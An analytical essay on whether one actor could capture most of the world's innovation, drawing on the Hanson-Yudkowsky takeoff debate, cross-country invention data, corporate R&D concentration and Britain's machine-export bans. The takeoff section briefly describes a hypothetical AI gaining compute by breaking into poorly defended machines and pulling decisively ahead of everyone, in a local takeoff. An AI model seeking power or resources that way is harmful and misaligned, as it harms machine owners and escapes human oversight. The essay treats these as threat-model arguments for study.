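# Can one actor capture most of the world's innovation? Historical and econometric evidence, and what it implies for automated AI research

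## The question and the debate it comes from

Economists and historians of technology who study patent monopolies, export bans and guarded industrial secrets have asked whether a single actor can capture most of the world's innovation. An actor is any single decision-maker, such as a company, a research project or a state. More recently, the question has come up in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems learn to do AI research, the project that owns the best ones could use them to build better ones, and might leave every competitor behind.

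The argument over that possibility took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments; "foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson reasoned from the history of innovation and economic growth, which Yudkowsky thought was a poor guide to machines that redesign themselves.

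### Three meanings of "capture"

Capturing innovation can mean producing most innovations, stopping others from using them, or keeping most of the gains. People tend to conflate these, but an invented example shows how easily one can happen without the others.

Suppose the battery industry develops 100 new techniques over ten years, worth $10 billion in all. A company called Alder invents 80 of them, worth $8 billion. Its rivals buy its batteries, take them apart and sell near-copies within a year, so wholesale prices collapse and Alder ends up with $400 million. Alder has produced most of the innovation but has kept only 5% of what its work was worth, and it hasn't stopped anyone else from using its techniques. Cedar, which owns the only chain of shops that sells batteries, has invented nothing. It buys batteries at low prices, sells them at high prices and keeps $6 billion. Birch, a state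 laboratory, has invented one coating, which it uses only in submarines. It keeps the coating secret so that nobody else can use it, and earns nothing from it.

Alder's rivals benefited from a knowledge spillover when they learned from taking its batteries apart. A knowledge spillover is knowledge that one actor's research creates and that others use without paying its full worth. Appropriability is the extent to which an innovator can keep the gains from its innovation, and Alder's is low. It would be higher if the batteries depended on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that documents and patents do not convey. A rival with Alder's full recipe might then still make bad batteries for years. Hanson remarked in a post on manufacturing that producers would like to automate everything but often do not fully know how they achieve the quality they do.

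### Local and distributed takeoff

In a local takeoff, one AI project improves so fast that it outpaces the rest of the world combined. In a distributed takeoff, AI progress speeds up across many actors, and none gets far ahead of the others.

Either kind of takeoff could be very fast. Hanson is sceptical of local takeoff, but he expects an acceleration that most economists would find outlandish. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that farming and industry had each abruptly changed the economy's growth rate, and that another such change could lie ahead. His post *Flexible Law Wins* roughly forecasts that within a century or so, the world economy would go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few weeks or less, over a space of about five years. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about "the relative rate of growth of one AI system", meaning relative to the entire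 rest of the world. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes the passage.

The scenario Hanson attacks also starts with a small actor. In his description, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, one AI system and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and race ahead. A company or state that already holds a large part of the world's compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) would need to gain much less to reach the same position, so some of Hanson's objections are weaker against an actor of that size.

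### Hanson: many small pieces, widely shared

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that is looking for investors. UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to improve them in private over many rounds. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main advances to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

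Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a set of tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team had an early start on what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century, and a plan for compounding that start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have changed much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's failure shows how hard it is to produce most of a technology in one place, but it is little evidence about whether secrecy, the other half of the UberTool plan, would have helped,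 because he demonstrated his work in public.

A few days later Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor ends up ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows when competitors need inputs from each other, when they share standards, and when information leaks, because others can then copy the best. He applied this list to history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry gave early adopters a much smaller lead over late ones. Some places gained by being first, but no single farm, firm or country took over the world. Hanson attributed the smaller lead mainly to information leaking more easily.

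Hanson added an argument about self-sufficiency from an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that advances in each part of the world economy depend on advances in all the other parts. A local takeoff therefore needs an area of technology that is both very powerful and nearly independent, so that a small group can keep making progress in it unaided. Hanson conceded that small isolated groups grow more capable over time, but said that groups that trade also grow and stay far ahead of them. On this view, a project that works in secret gives up some of what it could have learned and bought outside.

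Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

### Yudkowsky: a change in the innovator

Yudkowsky's reply centred on the point that every human inventor, from the first farmers to computer engineers, has worked with much the same brain. Science and writing improved what people did with their brains, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain itself. An AI that could redesign its own reasoning would change the inventor itself, whereas Engelbart's tools made the people who built them only slightly better at inventing.

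Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, y = mt. If an investor reinvests it, the holding grows as dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). If both start with 1 and m is 0.1 a year, then after 50 years the first has received 5 in interest on top of the original 1, while the second holds about 148. Human technology already compounds this way, even though the human brain stays fixed. Yudkowsky argued that if the brain improved too, the process should either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

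That argument is about speed, and speed alone does not make a takeoff local. If two projects follow the same exponential curve a month apart, the ratio between them never changes. Yudkowsky therefore gave several further reasons why one project could get ahead of the whole world. A slowly improving AI might suddenly get far more compute, by renting it or breaking into poorly defended machines, and so pass the point at which its improvements sustain themselves. He also argued that the abilities of separate minds don't simply add up. Four chimpanzees do not make one human, and a thousand scientists communicating in words may not match a single mind that has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly.

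Yudkowsky also expected rival AIs to be poor trading partners. AI projects in 2008 had so little design in common that an improvement to one would rarely fit another. An AI with a decisive lead would also have little reason to trade if its goals gave no weight to anyone else's. He assigned sharing a value of 10 units and taking everything a value of 1,000.

In Yudkowsky's parable *Surprised by Brains*, posted on 23 November 2008, two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about what early humans might achieve. The sceptic asks why chimpanzees, which share 95% of the human genome, should not join the exchange of ideas, since the law of comparative advantage makes even a partner who is worse at everything worth trading with. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything it could offer in return is worth. One commenter replied that useful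 genes could not pass from humans to chimpanzees, but that innovations spread among humans by imitation and communication. Hanson then asked what he considered the key question, which was why, in a society like today's but with several AIs in it, one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others. The answer depends largely on whether the gap between the best AI and the second-best is more like the gap between a human and a chimpanzee or the gap between two humans.

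Yudkowsky also wrote about the lag, the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. He imagined a tight race to run emulated human researchers on computers, which one state wins by a day. At ten thousand times human speed, its researchers do about a year's work in the first hour. If they use that year to become ten times faster, they do another ten years' work in the second hour. Yudkowsky didn't expect this scenario to happen, but used it to argue that races become less stable as the racers depend less on the outside world. A laboratory with a battery 50% better than anyone else's must still get a factory built, and others catch up in the meantime, whereas an improvement that goes straight back into research can be used immediately.

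Yudkowsky eventually distinguished three kinds of technological progress. If progress is smooth, no one wins everything, even if no one shares. If it is steep, a leader who trades with others remains one of many, but if everyone hoards their discoveries, the leader's gains compound and it pulls away. If there are cliffs, one more discovery lets its finder take over, however freely everyone shared before. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs. Hanson objected that any technology starts to look winner-take-all once people expect their rivals to treat it that way. He wrote that it would take a very good argument to show that AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology, and that he had not yet seen one.

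### What Yudkowsky added in 2013

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, states the difficulty for his own side more sharply than the posts did. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, why doesn't the leading country pull further and further ahead of the next? He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because genetic improvements could not spread from one to the other. On this account, compounding produces a runaway leader only where something blocks the spillovers.

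He then described two extreme outcomes. ("Global" is his word for what is here called distributed.)

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ so much that relearning a lesson is easier than importing it | AIs are alike and trade code and algorithms freely |
| Leading projects | Few, and they publish little | Very many |
| Source of improvement | Mostly the AI's work on itself | Mostly the wider economy of AIs and published research |
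| Use of a discovery | The finder keeps it and reinvests it | The finder sells it to many others |
| A small lead | Seven days grow into a gulf | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge |
| End state | One project can restrict all the others | Much trade and no global coordination |

These conditions need not occur together, since a world could have few leading projects whose ideas still leak widely. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mostly because he expected the returns from an AI reinvesting its intelligence in itself to be large enough to outweigh the other conditions. If some trick led to superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery, no runner-up would happen to find it in the same five seconds. He did not think anything that extreme was plausible, and the argument weakens steadily as the delay grows from seconds to months. Hanson's arguments, together with the example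 of open-source chess programs, which had sped up progress by sharing algorithms, had also moved him significantly towards taking a global takeoff seriously.

He remarks that humans might gain very little even from a takeoff spread over many AIs. The AIs would share their innovations widely with each other, but a better algorithm for a machine cannot be installed in a brain.

### From past cases to automated AI research

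*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, follows the debate to the end of 2021, by which time the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the gradualist side. Christiano's main claim was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The essay also notes that Hanson expected emulated brains to come before other human-level AI, and that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. This counts against Hanson's forecast of how human-level AI would arrive, but it doesn't affect his argument about leaks.

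The same essay uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which people trade analogies back and forth. One person says that AI resembles farming, so it will be slow, and another says that it resembles the step from chimpanzees to humans, so it will be fast. Anyone who reasons from past innovators to future AI projects risks doing the same. By this reasoning, if past leaders produced only part of the world's new technology and rivals soon learned what they knew, automated AI research should also leave many actors close together. If some leaders did shut everyone out for a long time, a local takeoff becomes more plausible.

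Either way, the inference assumes that the mechanisms that spread or confined knowledge in the past would still operate. Some might not. Engineers take tacit knowledge with them when they change employers, but automated AI researchers would not change employers. Rivals also learn by taking products apart, which they could not do if a project used its best systems only in-house, as UberTool planned to. Other changes would favour the followers. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who copied it would get all of its skill at once, whereas a rival factory would have had to hire away the workforce. Formal models of a leader and a follower quantify these channels. A past case is therefore useful to the extent that we can identify which mechanism operated in it and whether the same mechanism would operate in AI research.

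This gives four questions to ask of each case. One is what share of innovative output the leader produced, and of what total, since a company can dominate one industry and still produce a tiny share of the world's inventions. Another is how long others took to catch up. The same lag in years represents a larger technological gap when progress is faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If that century of progress took four years, a follower one year behind would be missing about 25 years of progress at the old pace.

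It also matters whether the lead was protected by patents, secrecy, tacit knowledge, high cost or control of a scarce material, because only some of these would protect an AI project. Who gained matters too, since customers, suppliers, imitators and foreign countries can each gain more from an invention than the company or state that made it.

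## How concentrated invention has been among countries and companies

The longest records of who invents cover countries, not companies. Even these were limited until recently, because patent laws differ too much between countries for easy comparison and figures for research spending go back only a few decades. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to compile a list of the world's inventions from the English Wikipedia, with a date and a country for each.

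### Turning Wikipedia into a list of inventions

The economists began with every article tagged as science or technology. They gave each article's title and a short description to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and told it to keep any novel device, method, process or system and to remove people, companies, theories and individual bridges or dams. They also excluded minor versions of a product, such as the iPhone 13, while keeping the iPhone itself.

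In a second pass, the model recorded from each remaining article the year when the technology first became workable, the country where that happened, the type of inventor and the field of use. If an article gave no clear date or place, the model could use its general knowledge. The economists then removed 1,914 entries that were duplicates, fictional devices or proposals that never led to a working version. That left 54,079 innovations, dating from about five million years ago (a hunting weapon) to 1999. They stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later inventions fully.

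The well-known cases came out as expected, with Newcomen's steam engine in Britain in 1712, the automobile in Germany in 1886 and the microprocessor in the United States in 1971, but famous inventions are easy to get right. Every article also has the same weight, so the transistor counts as much as a tool that hardly anyone uses. The totals therefore measure how many inventions somebody thought worth an article, which is only loosely related to their value.

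An English-language encyclopedia might also favour English-speaking countries. To check, Buera and colleagues ranked countries by Wikipedia innovations per head and by patent applications per head for 1970 to 1999. The two rankings agreed well, and English-speaking countries did not systematically rank higher on Wikipedia innovations than on patents. They also calculated innovations per patent for nine major countries from 1960 onwards. Britain had about one Wikipedia innovation per 1,000 patents, much like France, Germany and Italy. The United States had between three and seven for most of the period, although Italy in the 1960s and the Netherlands in the late 1990s had more.

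The British figure is good evidence against a bias towards English, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards the United States. Buera and colleagues suggest that countries differ in how often their research leads to milestone inventions. That may be right, but the ratio would look the same if Wikipedia's editors wrote more articles about American products. By 1990 the United States had about 70% of the recorded innovations. If Wikipedia had over-recorded American inventions threefold relative to everyone else's, the corrected share would be roughly 44%, and the country would still lead by a wide margin but without a majority.

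### Half of the world's inventions from one or two countries

Over the last three centuries, one or two countries were enough to account for half of the world's innovations, and they had less than 10% of its population and a minority of its output. Britain's share reached roughly one half by 1800, near the height of the Industrial Revolution. The United States overtook it around 1890, even though Parliament had for decades forbidden the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. By 1990 Britain's share was below one tenth. (These shares cover the 63 countries with long records of output, and each counts the previous 50 years, so a change of leader shows up late.)

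Britain's innovations per head kept growing modestly after the Industrial Revolution, but the American figure rose steadily for two centuries and was about twice Britain's by the late twentieth century. A country can therefore lose a dominant share of the world's innovation without getting worse at research.

Innovation per head also varies across countries far more than income per head. Buera and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Since 1500, it has been around two for innovations per head and has stayed below one for income per head. Some countries have gained greatly from innovations they did not produce. Australia and Canada became rich while inventing relatively little. Between 1950 and 2000, income per head rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, though both made only modest numbers of inventions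 per head at home.

The dataset ends before China's rise as a research power. More recent figures measure spending on research and development (R&D) rather than the inventions that result. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world spent about $3.8 trillion on R&D in 2024, with the United States and China spending about $1 trillion each. The two countries still account for about half of the total, but neither is far ahead of the other. WIPO's *End of Year Edition* (2025), from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, estimates that the American share has fallen by 9.7 percentage points since 2000 and that China's has risen by more than 23.

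Both organisations convert currencies at purchasing-power parity, the rates at which money buys the same amount of goods in each country. This makes Chinese research spending look larger than it does at market exchange rates. At market rates, according to the OECD, China spent about half as much as the United States in 2024, up from 8% in 2004. By either measure, China started far behind and closed much of the gap in spending within a generation.

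### Growth from other countries' inventions

If inventions spread, a country should grow faster after the leading country invents more, as well as after it invents more itself. Buera and colleagues tested both with regressions of the form

growth in income per head over the next *h* years = country constant + *b* × recent innovations + controls

where *h* runs up to ten years. "Recent innovations" means those of the past decade divided by the world's stock of innovations ten years earlier. The controls include the country's current income and its growth in recent years. For the effect of the leader, they replaced the country's own innovations with those of whichever country had invented most in the past decade, dropped that country from the sample and controlled for each remaining country's own inventions.

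A country's own inventions and the leader's inventions both predicted faster growth in that country. After 1900, its own inventions became a weaker predictor and the leader's became a stronger one. The poorest quarter of countries gained much less from the leader's inventions than the richest quarter, and their distance from the leader did not explain the difference.

These are correlations, and the one with the leader's count is easier to doubt. In any year that count is the same for every other country, so the regression can't fully separate its effect from other worldwide changes. After the Second World War, for instance, American inventors were very productive while Europe and Japan were rebuilding, and much of the growth from rebuilding would have happened regardless of American invention.

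A further test partly avoids this problem. The economists divided inventions into six broad fields and asked whether the leader's work in one field preceded other countries' inventions in the same field or in all of them. They controlled for anything that changed a country's overall inventiveness in a given year. Almost all of the effect was within the same field. A general boom or a spreading culture of invention should have raised the other fields too, so this looks like people learning specific things from the leader. However, the overall effect on other countries' inventions was modest.

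This result may also weaken Hanson's argument that progress in each part of the economy depends on progress in all the others. If ideas from abroad mostly help inventors in the same field, a project that specialises might miss less than Hanson supposed. But the test uses only six very broad fields, one of which combines telecommunications and information processing. It also leaves out the materials, machines and money that one industry gets from another, and Hanson's argument depends on those too.

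In 1999 the economists Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum fitted a model of how ideas spread between countries to data on patents, productivity and research in the five leading research economies. They estimated that research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five. Wolfgang Keller, in a 2004 survey of international technology diffusion, attributed 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries to foreign technology. A high figure is unsurprising for a small country, since nearly all research happens elsewhere. Eaton and Kortum's result is more striking because Germany, France and Britain were major inventors themselves.

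In the model from *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (Buera and Oberfield, 2020), new ideas combine with insights from other countries, and how fast a country's knowledge grows depends on how much it trades with each partner and how much those partners know. In this model, a leader that tried to protect its knowledge by selling nothing abroad would teach others less, but it would also learn less from them.

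### Using a technology and building on it

Buera and colleagues distinguish two barriers to the spread of ideas between countries. Barriers to adoption delay producers from using foreign technology, while barriers to research spillovers delay inventors from building on it. For example, a factory can run an imported machine for years before any local engineer could design a better one.

In their model, each foreign idea that a country does not yet have becomes available there with a fixed probability *p* per decade. The chance that an idea is available *k* decades after its invention is therefore

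1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Each country has one value of *p* for adoption and another for research, both estimated from how strongly its output and inventions responded to recent inventions elsewhere since 1500. For most countries, the research value is lower. The gap is very large for the United States, where *p* is 0.913 for adoption and 0.054 for research. These values apply to ideas from the same continent. Adoption from another continent is about half as fast, and research spillovers can be no faster across continents than within them. The estimates imply the following for a European invention.

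| Years since the invention | Chance that American producers can use it | Chance that American inventors can build on it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 45% | at most 5% |
| 20 | about 69% | at most 11% |
| 50 | about 95% | at most 24% |

The last column is hard to take literally. It would mean that in 1990 American engineers still could not build on most of what Europeans had invented in the late 1930s, when the first jet engines appeared. A more cautious reading is that the number of American inventions has moved largely independently of the number made abroad. The model also holds every barrier constant for five centuries, which the economists acknowledge is restrictive, so a low average could hide much faster learning in recent decades.

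In the model, income per head rises with the square root of the stock of technologies a country can reach, so doubling that stock raises income by about 41%. If every country could have adopted foreign technologies at full speed, income per head in 1990 would have been about 2.6 times as high on average. Most of the gain would have gone to isolated countries such as Zambia and Uganda, while the United States would have gained about 1%. If the barriers to research spillovers had been removed instead, inventors everywhere would have added more to the common stock, and almost every country's income would have risen by a similar proportion, to about 2.5 times its actual level on average.

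The economists also tried the reverse, capping the adoption probability at 5% per decade everywhere. Belgium, Denmark and New Zealand would each lose more than 60% of their income, but the United States would lose almost nothing. This supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument about isolation, since a sufficiently productive leader could apparently do without other people's technology. But the United States had about 250 million people in 1990, and its inventors could learn from one another. Engelbart's team had far fewer inventors of its own, as would any single company.

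In the model, foreign ideas give inventors insights, but they also make a local invention less likely to be the best one available, which lowers what its inventor can expect to earn. The first effect is slightly larger, so a country's inventions increase by about 3% when the stock of accessible ideas grows by 10%.

This explains little of how Britain and the United States came to lead. Around 1800 Britain invented about ten times as much as the average inventing country. In the model, better access to ideas accounts for only a small part of that lead, and most of the rest comes from research productivity, a term for whatever population and access don't explain. Access accounts for about a third of the American lead in the twentieth century, largely because a growing population gave American inventors more domestic ideas to draw on.

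### The largest companies' share of research

Companies are much closer than countries to being single actors. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that spend the most on R&D, which together account for over 90% of business-funded R&D. They spent €1,446.2 billion in 2024. *2025 AB Endüstriyel AR-GE Yatırım Puan Tablosu*, Topyıldız's Turkish summary of the Scoreboard, lists Amazon first with €65.3 billion (about $68 billion at the late-2024 exchange rate). That is 4.5% of the 2,000 companies' total.

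The German government's Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation lists the rest of the top ten, in order, as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Huawei, Samsung, Volkswagen, Johnson & Johnson and Intel. The trade magazine R&D World published projected 2024 spending for all except Johnson & Johnson. If the ranking is right, its spending must fall between Volkswagen's $20.5 billion and Intel's $16.8 billion. Including Amazon, the ten companies' spending totals roughly $330 billion.

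The companies' spending is in dollars at market exchange rates, but the OECD's world total is in dollars at purchasing-power parity, so dividing one by the other mixes two units. Converting only China and the European Union to market rates, using the OECD's ratios, lowers the world total from $3.8 trillion to about $3.1 trillion. The table shows the companies' share of each total.

| | R&D in 2024 | Share of the top 2,000 companies | Share of world R&D, $3.8 trillion | Share of world R&D, $3.1 trillion |
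|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $68 billion | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Top five | $225 billion | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| Top ten | $330 billion | 22% | 9% | 11% |

Amazon's figure is the least certain. The previous edition of the Scoreboard left Amazon out because its R&D reporting is not comparable to other firms', according to Science|Business' *EU private R&D spending ticks up, but still trails the US*. Amazon publishes a broader figure for "technology and infrastructure", which R&D World lists at $85.6 billion for 2023. Using that instead would put Amazon at between 2% and 3% of world R&D. Without Amazon, Alphabet leads with between 1% and 2%.

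One or two countries produced at least half of the world's inventions, whereas it took about a hundred companies to reach half of corporate R&D spending. In 2022, the hundred companies that spent the most on R&D accounted for 50.3% of the spending of the top 2,500, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Amazon would have to increase its R&D spending about 55-fold to match the rest of the world combined, even if no one else increased theirs.

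Spending is becoming more concentrated at the very top. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple doubled their share of the Scoreboard's total over the past decade to around 15%, Science|Business reports. That rise is partly a result of selecting companies that lead today. Comparing their current share with that of the five companies that led a decade ago would show a smaller rise. The trend has probably continued, though. R&D World's *2026 Global R&D Funding Forecast* (2026) puts Alphabet and Meta's combined R&D spending at nearly that of the ten largest drugmakers.

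Spending could understate a company's importance if the company gets more out of each dollar than its rivals do. Patents are a rough measure of output, and they have also become more concentrated. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates found that the 1% of patenting firms in the United States with the largest stocks of patents received well under half of new patents in the early 1980s and about half in the 2010s. That 1% is still a large group of companies, many of which compete with each other. Large firms may also patent more of what they invent to keep rivals out. The increase is stronger evidence that large firms have an advantage over small ones than that any single firm could dominate.

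### From a country's share to an organisation's

Many organisations contributed to the United States' 70% share of the world's inventions in 1990, so that share doesn't show that one organisation could make as many. The latest Scoreboard includes 674 American companies, which together account for 47% of its total spending. Amazon accounts for less than a tenth of what those companies spend, and about 7% of all American R&D. If Amazon also made 7% of American inventions, and the United States still made 70% of the world's inventions, Amazon would make about 5% of the world's total.

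Buera and colleagues' model treats a country as a collection of many small places, each of which produces a negligible part of the ideas it uses. Domestic ideas reach every place in the country within a decade, but foreign ideas can take much longer. A large country's advantage in the model comes from its inventors learning from each other quickly. A company that kept its discoveries to itself would give up this exchange of ideas, which helped its country to lead.

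Mathematics and literature are also far more concentrated among countries than population or output, and until the twentieth century mathematics was even more concentrated than technology. Mathematicians can't patent theorems and usually publish them, so extreme concentration can arise even when nobody restricts access to discoveries. Buera and colleagues take this as a sign that creative people benefit from working near each other, and that patents are unlikely to be the main reason invention is so concentrated.

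The comparison does not rule out one organisation dominating a single field. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, held many of the key patents in its industry, and a few companies today have a far larger share of the world's AI compute than of its R&D. Whether an organisation that dominates one field could come to dominate innovation in general depends on how much that field contributes to others. An AI system that could do research in every field would contribute more than telephones did.

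A government might also try to make a whole country behave like one actor by deciding what its inventors may sell, whom they may work for and what they may publish. It could do this to guard a lead it did not create. The dataset contains little evidence that governments created the leads of Britain or the United States. Inventions by companies and individuals are at least as concentrated as those by governments, universities and the military, and they tend to come slightly earlier.

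## Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers

Britain is the clearest case of a government that tried to keep its inventors' technology at home. In 1696 Parliament banned the export of the frames that knitted silk stockings, and over the next century it extended the ban to one industry after another. From 1718 it also restricted skilled workers from taking their trades to foreign countries. Parliament repealed the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machines in 1843.

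### What Parliament banned

Parliament generally extended the ban to an industry once that industry had something worth copying. The laws, listed in the historian David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), covered the metal trades from 1785 and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods from 1786. In 1799 Parliament made it a crime to recruit coal miners for work abroad.

| Offence | Penalty |
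|---|---|
| Recruiting a skilled worker for a foreign country | £500 per worker and a year in prison; £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence |
| Shipping banned machines, or parts, models or plans of them | Loss of the goods and £200 |
| Knowingly carrying them, as a ship's captain | £100; a naval captain also lost the post |
| Knowingly clearing them, as a customs officer | £100 and dismissal |
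| Preparing to emigrate, as a skilled worker | Prison until the worker gave security to stay |
| Working abroad and ignoring an official warning to return | Loss of all property in Britain and of the status of a subject |

An unskilled labourer earned about nine shillings a week in 1784, so the £500 fine was more than twenty years' wages. Anyone who sued an offender could keep half the fine, which gave neighbours and competitors a reason to inform.

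### Why the ban leaked

British officials had no good way to identify skilled workers at the docks. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote home in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He replied with a line from a satirical poem that blames such an oath on whoever demands it. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that many thousands of skilled workers left for Europe and the United States between 1770 and 1825.

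Machines were bulky, but exporters could take them apart. William Gladstone, who proposed the 1843 repeal as President of the Board of Trade, told Parliament on 10 August that customs officers could seize only the parts they found (Hansard, *House Of Commons*). He said hardly anyone else wanted an incomplete machine, so the original owners bought the parts back for almost nothing and exported them. The list of banned machines was also out of date and omitted some of the newest and most valuable ones. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery.

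Gladstone wanted the law repealed, so he had reason to stress its failures, but a customs official had told Parliament the same thing in 1824 and again in 1841. An opponent of repeal replied that the government should have monitored workshops instead of ports. Everyone in a district knew when a workshop was building for export, the opponent argued, so officials could have made machine-makers register what they built. Parliament never tried this. The ban's failure therefore shows that port inspections could not hold back the technology, but not whether closer supervision of a few dozen workshops could have.

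After 1824 the law was also inconsistent, because a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that it was illegal to send there. According to Hansard, one member of parliament argued in 1826 that it would be wiser to send the machines and keep the workers. The government instead licensed some exports case by case, and licence holders slipped extra parts into their shipments.

### Samuel Slater: a mill carried in memory

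Richard Arkwright's water frame spun cotton by drawing it through successively faster pairs of rollers, then twisting it on a spindle. His first water-powered mill opened at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship nearby, in a mill belonging to Arkwright's partner Jedediah Strutt, where he learned to maintain the machines and manage the people who ran them. In September 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York. He took no drawings or models, only the apprenticeship papers that proved his training.

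Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, had already bought spinning machines that American mechanics had copied from models, but could not get them to work properly. Slater judged them useless and agreed to build new ones from memory, reusing what parts he could. A local carpenter and a family of blacksmiths made the pieces. According to George White's 1836 memoir of Slater, the finished carding machine, which was meant to comb the raw cotton straight, rolled it into a lump. Slater and the craftsman who had made the cards eventually found that the wire teeth were not bent enough, and beat them into shape with a piece of grindstone.

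The mill, at Pawtucket, was spinning by December 1790. It had 72 spindles, while English mills of Arkwright's type commonly had about a thousand. This was 19 years after Cromford, but Slater's work took only about a year. For the rest of that time, American manufacturers lacked anyone who knew how the parts worked together. Brown's earlier machines show that a design was of little use without that knowledge.

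The ban may have contributed to the delay by discouraging people like Slater, but it wasn't the only cause. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing of such transfers to markets and technical constraints as well as to governments' efforts. Germans copied the water frame sooner, and the Cromford mill near Düsseldorf was spinning by 1784. The spinning jenny, a simpler hand-powered machine that James Hargreaves invented in the mid-1760s, reached France in 1771. A French inspector who first saw one at work in 1777 was astonished that nobody there had guessed its secret.

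### The Cockerills: from one mechanic to a competing industry

William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, left Britain in the 1790s and worked in Russia and Sweden before settling in 1799 in Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium. He too relied mainly on memory for his designs. The wool-carding and spinning machines he built for local merchants were running by about 1800, roughly ten to twenty years after Yorkshire manufacturers adopted similar ones. In 1807 he opened a workshop in Liège that made machines for sale.

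Unlike Slater, who had built machines to spin yarn, the Cockerills built machines to sell. In 1817 William's sons opened a works at nearby Seraing, which made steam engines, later smelted its own iron, and in 1835 built a locomotive, six years after George Stephenson's Rocket. The business needed a steady supply of British knowledge, which came through British mechanics the family hired and through drawings, models and machines that crossed the Channel, some of them illegally. It is hard to say how much each contributed. John Cockerill reportedly boasted that new British inventions reached Seraing within ten days. News of an invention may have arrived that fast, but a working copy hardly could have.

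Belgium's machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in the boom year of 1838. Gladstone argued that the ban had helped create this competitor. He cited Belgian machine-makers, who had complained that they were losing business because Britain had begun to license exports. Makers in Zurich had given up building cotton machinery for the same reason. British machine-makers told Gladstone that repeal would bring Lancashire £300,000 of orders. Under the ban they expected at most a tenth of that, much of it for models, which foreign workshops could copy.

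Gladstone also estimated how much protection the ban still gave to British cloth-makers:

1. A machine of equal quality cost 20 to 30% more from a foreign maker than from a British one.
2. If foreigners could buy British machines, they would pay about 10% for transport and another 10 to 15% in import duty, so they would save only 5 to 10%.
3. Machinery accounted for about 5% of the value of the cloth it made.
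4. Repeal would therefore make foreign cloth cheaper by 5 to 10% of that 5%, which is between a quarter and a half of one per cent.

The arithmetic holds only if foreign workshops could already build machines as good as the British ones. In the same speech, Gladstone described a new factory that opened in Bolton during a depression because its machines were slightly better, while factories with machines only a little older had to close. If such a small improvement could decide which factories survived, having the latest machines first was worth far more than half of one per cent.

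### What the inventors earned

The ban was meant to protect British manufacturers from foreign competitors, but it did nothing to protect inventors from competitors within Britain. Arkwright complained that even workers sworn to secrecy would talk for a penny more. Richard Roberts, who invented an automatic spinning machine, said of trade secrets that "a quart of ale will do wonders".

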